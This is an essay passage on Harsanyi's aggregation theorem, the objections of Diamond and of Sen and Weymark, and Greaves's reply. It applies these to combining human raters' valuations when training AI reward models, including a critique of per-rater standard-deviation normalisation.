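To see why, consider two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. They are equally good for everyone, so by the third condition they are equally good overall. The overall utility W therefore depends only on the individual utilities. An even chance of two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities, and it also gives the average of the two values of W. A function that always turns averages into averages in this way must be linear, apart from a constant:

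$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + c.$$

The third condition lets us make all the weights positive. Skalse and Abate describe their theorem as an analogue of Harsanyi's, with rewards in place of people. Theirs needs a separate proof because an agent can have infinitely many possible histories and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those histories.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Ann and Ben could have weights of 1 and 1 or of 1 and 2, and both sums would satisfy all three conditions. Choosing between them requires comparing Ann's gains with Ben's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning. Sen argued that a planner who ranks social outcomes may need them. Pivato (2013) shows in *Statistical utilitarianism* that even very noisy comparisons are often enough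 to estimate the sum accurately if the population is large enough and has certain statistical regularities.

The first condition is also open to dispute, as Peter Diamond argued in 1967. Suppose two equally ill patients need the only dose of a medicine. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the dose to the first patient. But under any weighted sum, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both.

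### The objection of Sen and Weymark

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Harsanyi's sum adds utilities that represent people's choices between gambles, and these may not measure well-being. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, maximising the sum of utilities may not maximise total well-being.

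| | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Option Y | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

A utilitarian would choose X, but Harsanyi's sum favours Y. The objection in the abstract of *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) is that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, while utilitarianism needs cardinal utility. Squaring positive expected utilities after averaging them changes no preference, so preferences alone don't show that the unsquared numbers measure well-being.

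Greaves replies that the objection assumes "well-being" already had a precise numerical meaning. Before decision theory, utilitarians could say that one life was going better than another, but the meaning of "well-being" didn't determine how to measure the difference. Harsanyi was therefore free to measure it by choices between gambles. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup" because, on this view, it is about what the word means.

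This is a reasonable defence of Harsanyi, but it leaves open which numbers a developer should collect. Dyer and Sarin's distinction between strength of preference and attitude to risk still matters in practice, because asking people about gambles and asking them to rate improvements can give different totals. Greaves also sets aside how to compare one person's units with another's.

### Dividing by each rater's standard deviation

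In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation before combining them. Unlike GRPO's division within each prompt, this keeps the ratios between one rater's prices for different prompts. But it assumes that the improvements each rater judged vary equally in value, so that some raters' prices are more spread out than others' only because the raters use different units.

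That could be false because the raters saw different prompts. If one rater values two medical corrections at $10 and $30, and another values two style improvements at $1 and $3, both sets of values become 1 and 3 after the division. Randomly assigning thousands of pairs to each rater would make this error small, because each rater would see a similar mixture.

The assumption could also be false because the raters care to different degrees. Suppose one rater prices two improvements at $1 and $3, and another prices the same improvements at $10 and $30. The division gives their preferences equal weight. That is right if the first rater is just poorer, but it exaggerates the first rater's preferences if they care less.

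Whitfill and Slocum treat the raters as stand-ins for a single developer and say they are not trying to balance the interests of different people. Each rater's prices therefore need to be proportional to the developer's values. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that combining raters could introduce errors of scale, but they see no sign of this because the combined prices have a single peak and thin tails. This check is weak because each rater's prices have been divided by their standard deviation. Prices with similar distributions would then form a single peak even if the division had put the raters on the wrong scales.

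A better check would be to have all the raters price the same few hundred pairs. If one rater's prices were consistently twice another's, the developer could halve the higher prices, whatever other prompts the two had seen. This would work if the raters were all estimating the same developer's values. If they were expressing their own preferences, the shared pairs wouldn't show whether higher prices came from stronger preferences or more money.
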